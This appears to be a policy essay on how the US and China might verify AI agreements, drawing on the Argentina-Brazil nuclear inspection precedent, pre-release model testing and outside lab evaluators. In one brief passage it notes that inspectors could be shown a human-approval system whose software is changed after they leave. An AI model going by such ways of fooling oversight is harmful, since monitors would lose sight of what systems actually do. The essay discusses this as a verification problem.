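Testing is the most likely subject for a first rule that inspectors could check. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required certain tests, inspectors could ask for the results for each newly released model. They would not need to account for every chip, but they could miss a dangerous model that a developer kept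 secret and used internally.

The two presidents went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Bessent, who said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard, because an army could show inspectors a system that waits for a human's approval, then change the software after they left.

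Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued at the same summit. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the two governments might prefer to build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade. Argentina and Brazil started in a similar way, with a 1980 agreement on nuclear trade and research, and inspections began more than ten years later.

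The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Public reports leave it unclear whether the meeting took place or what it achieved.

Nothing so far is like the visits that Argentine and Brazilian presidents and technicians made to each other's secret plants. The closest thing is a promise by two American companies. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators who work in a laboratory every day should learn far more than a president on a tour. But the companies can withdraw the promise, and it gives the Chinese government no right to see what the evaluators find.

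Outside evaluators could still help a later inspectorate, much as the IAEA's early inspections of imported reactors helped ABACC. If the evaluators lead AI companies to keep reliable records of their training runs, future inspectors will be able to check those records.

The American and Chinese armed forces have more practice dealing with each other. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Disagreements within the Brazilian government similarly delayed nuclear inspection in the 1980s.

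As far as is publicly known, neither the United States nor China has given the other a list of its large data centres or invited the other's specialists to inspect one. Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and ABACC made its first inspection about five years later, in the second half of 1992. If an American or Chinese official made a similar visit in 2027 and the same pace followed, a joint inspectorate would start work in 2032. It could happen sooner, because those five years included the wait for Collor to take office.
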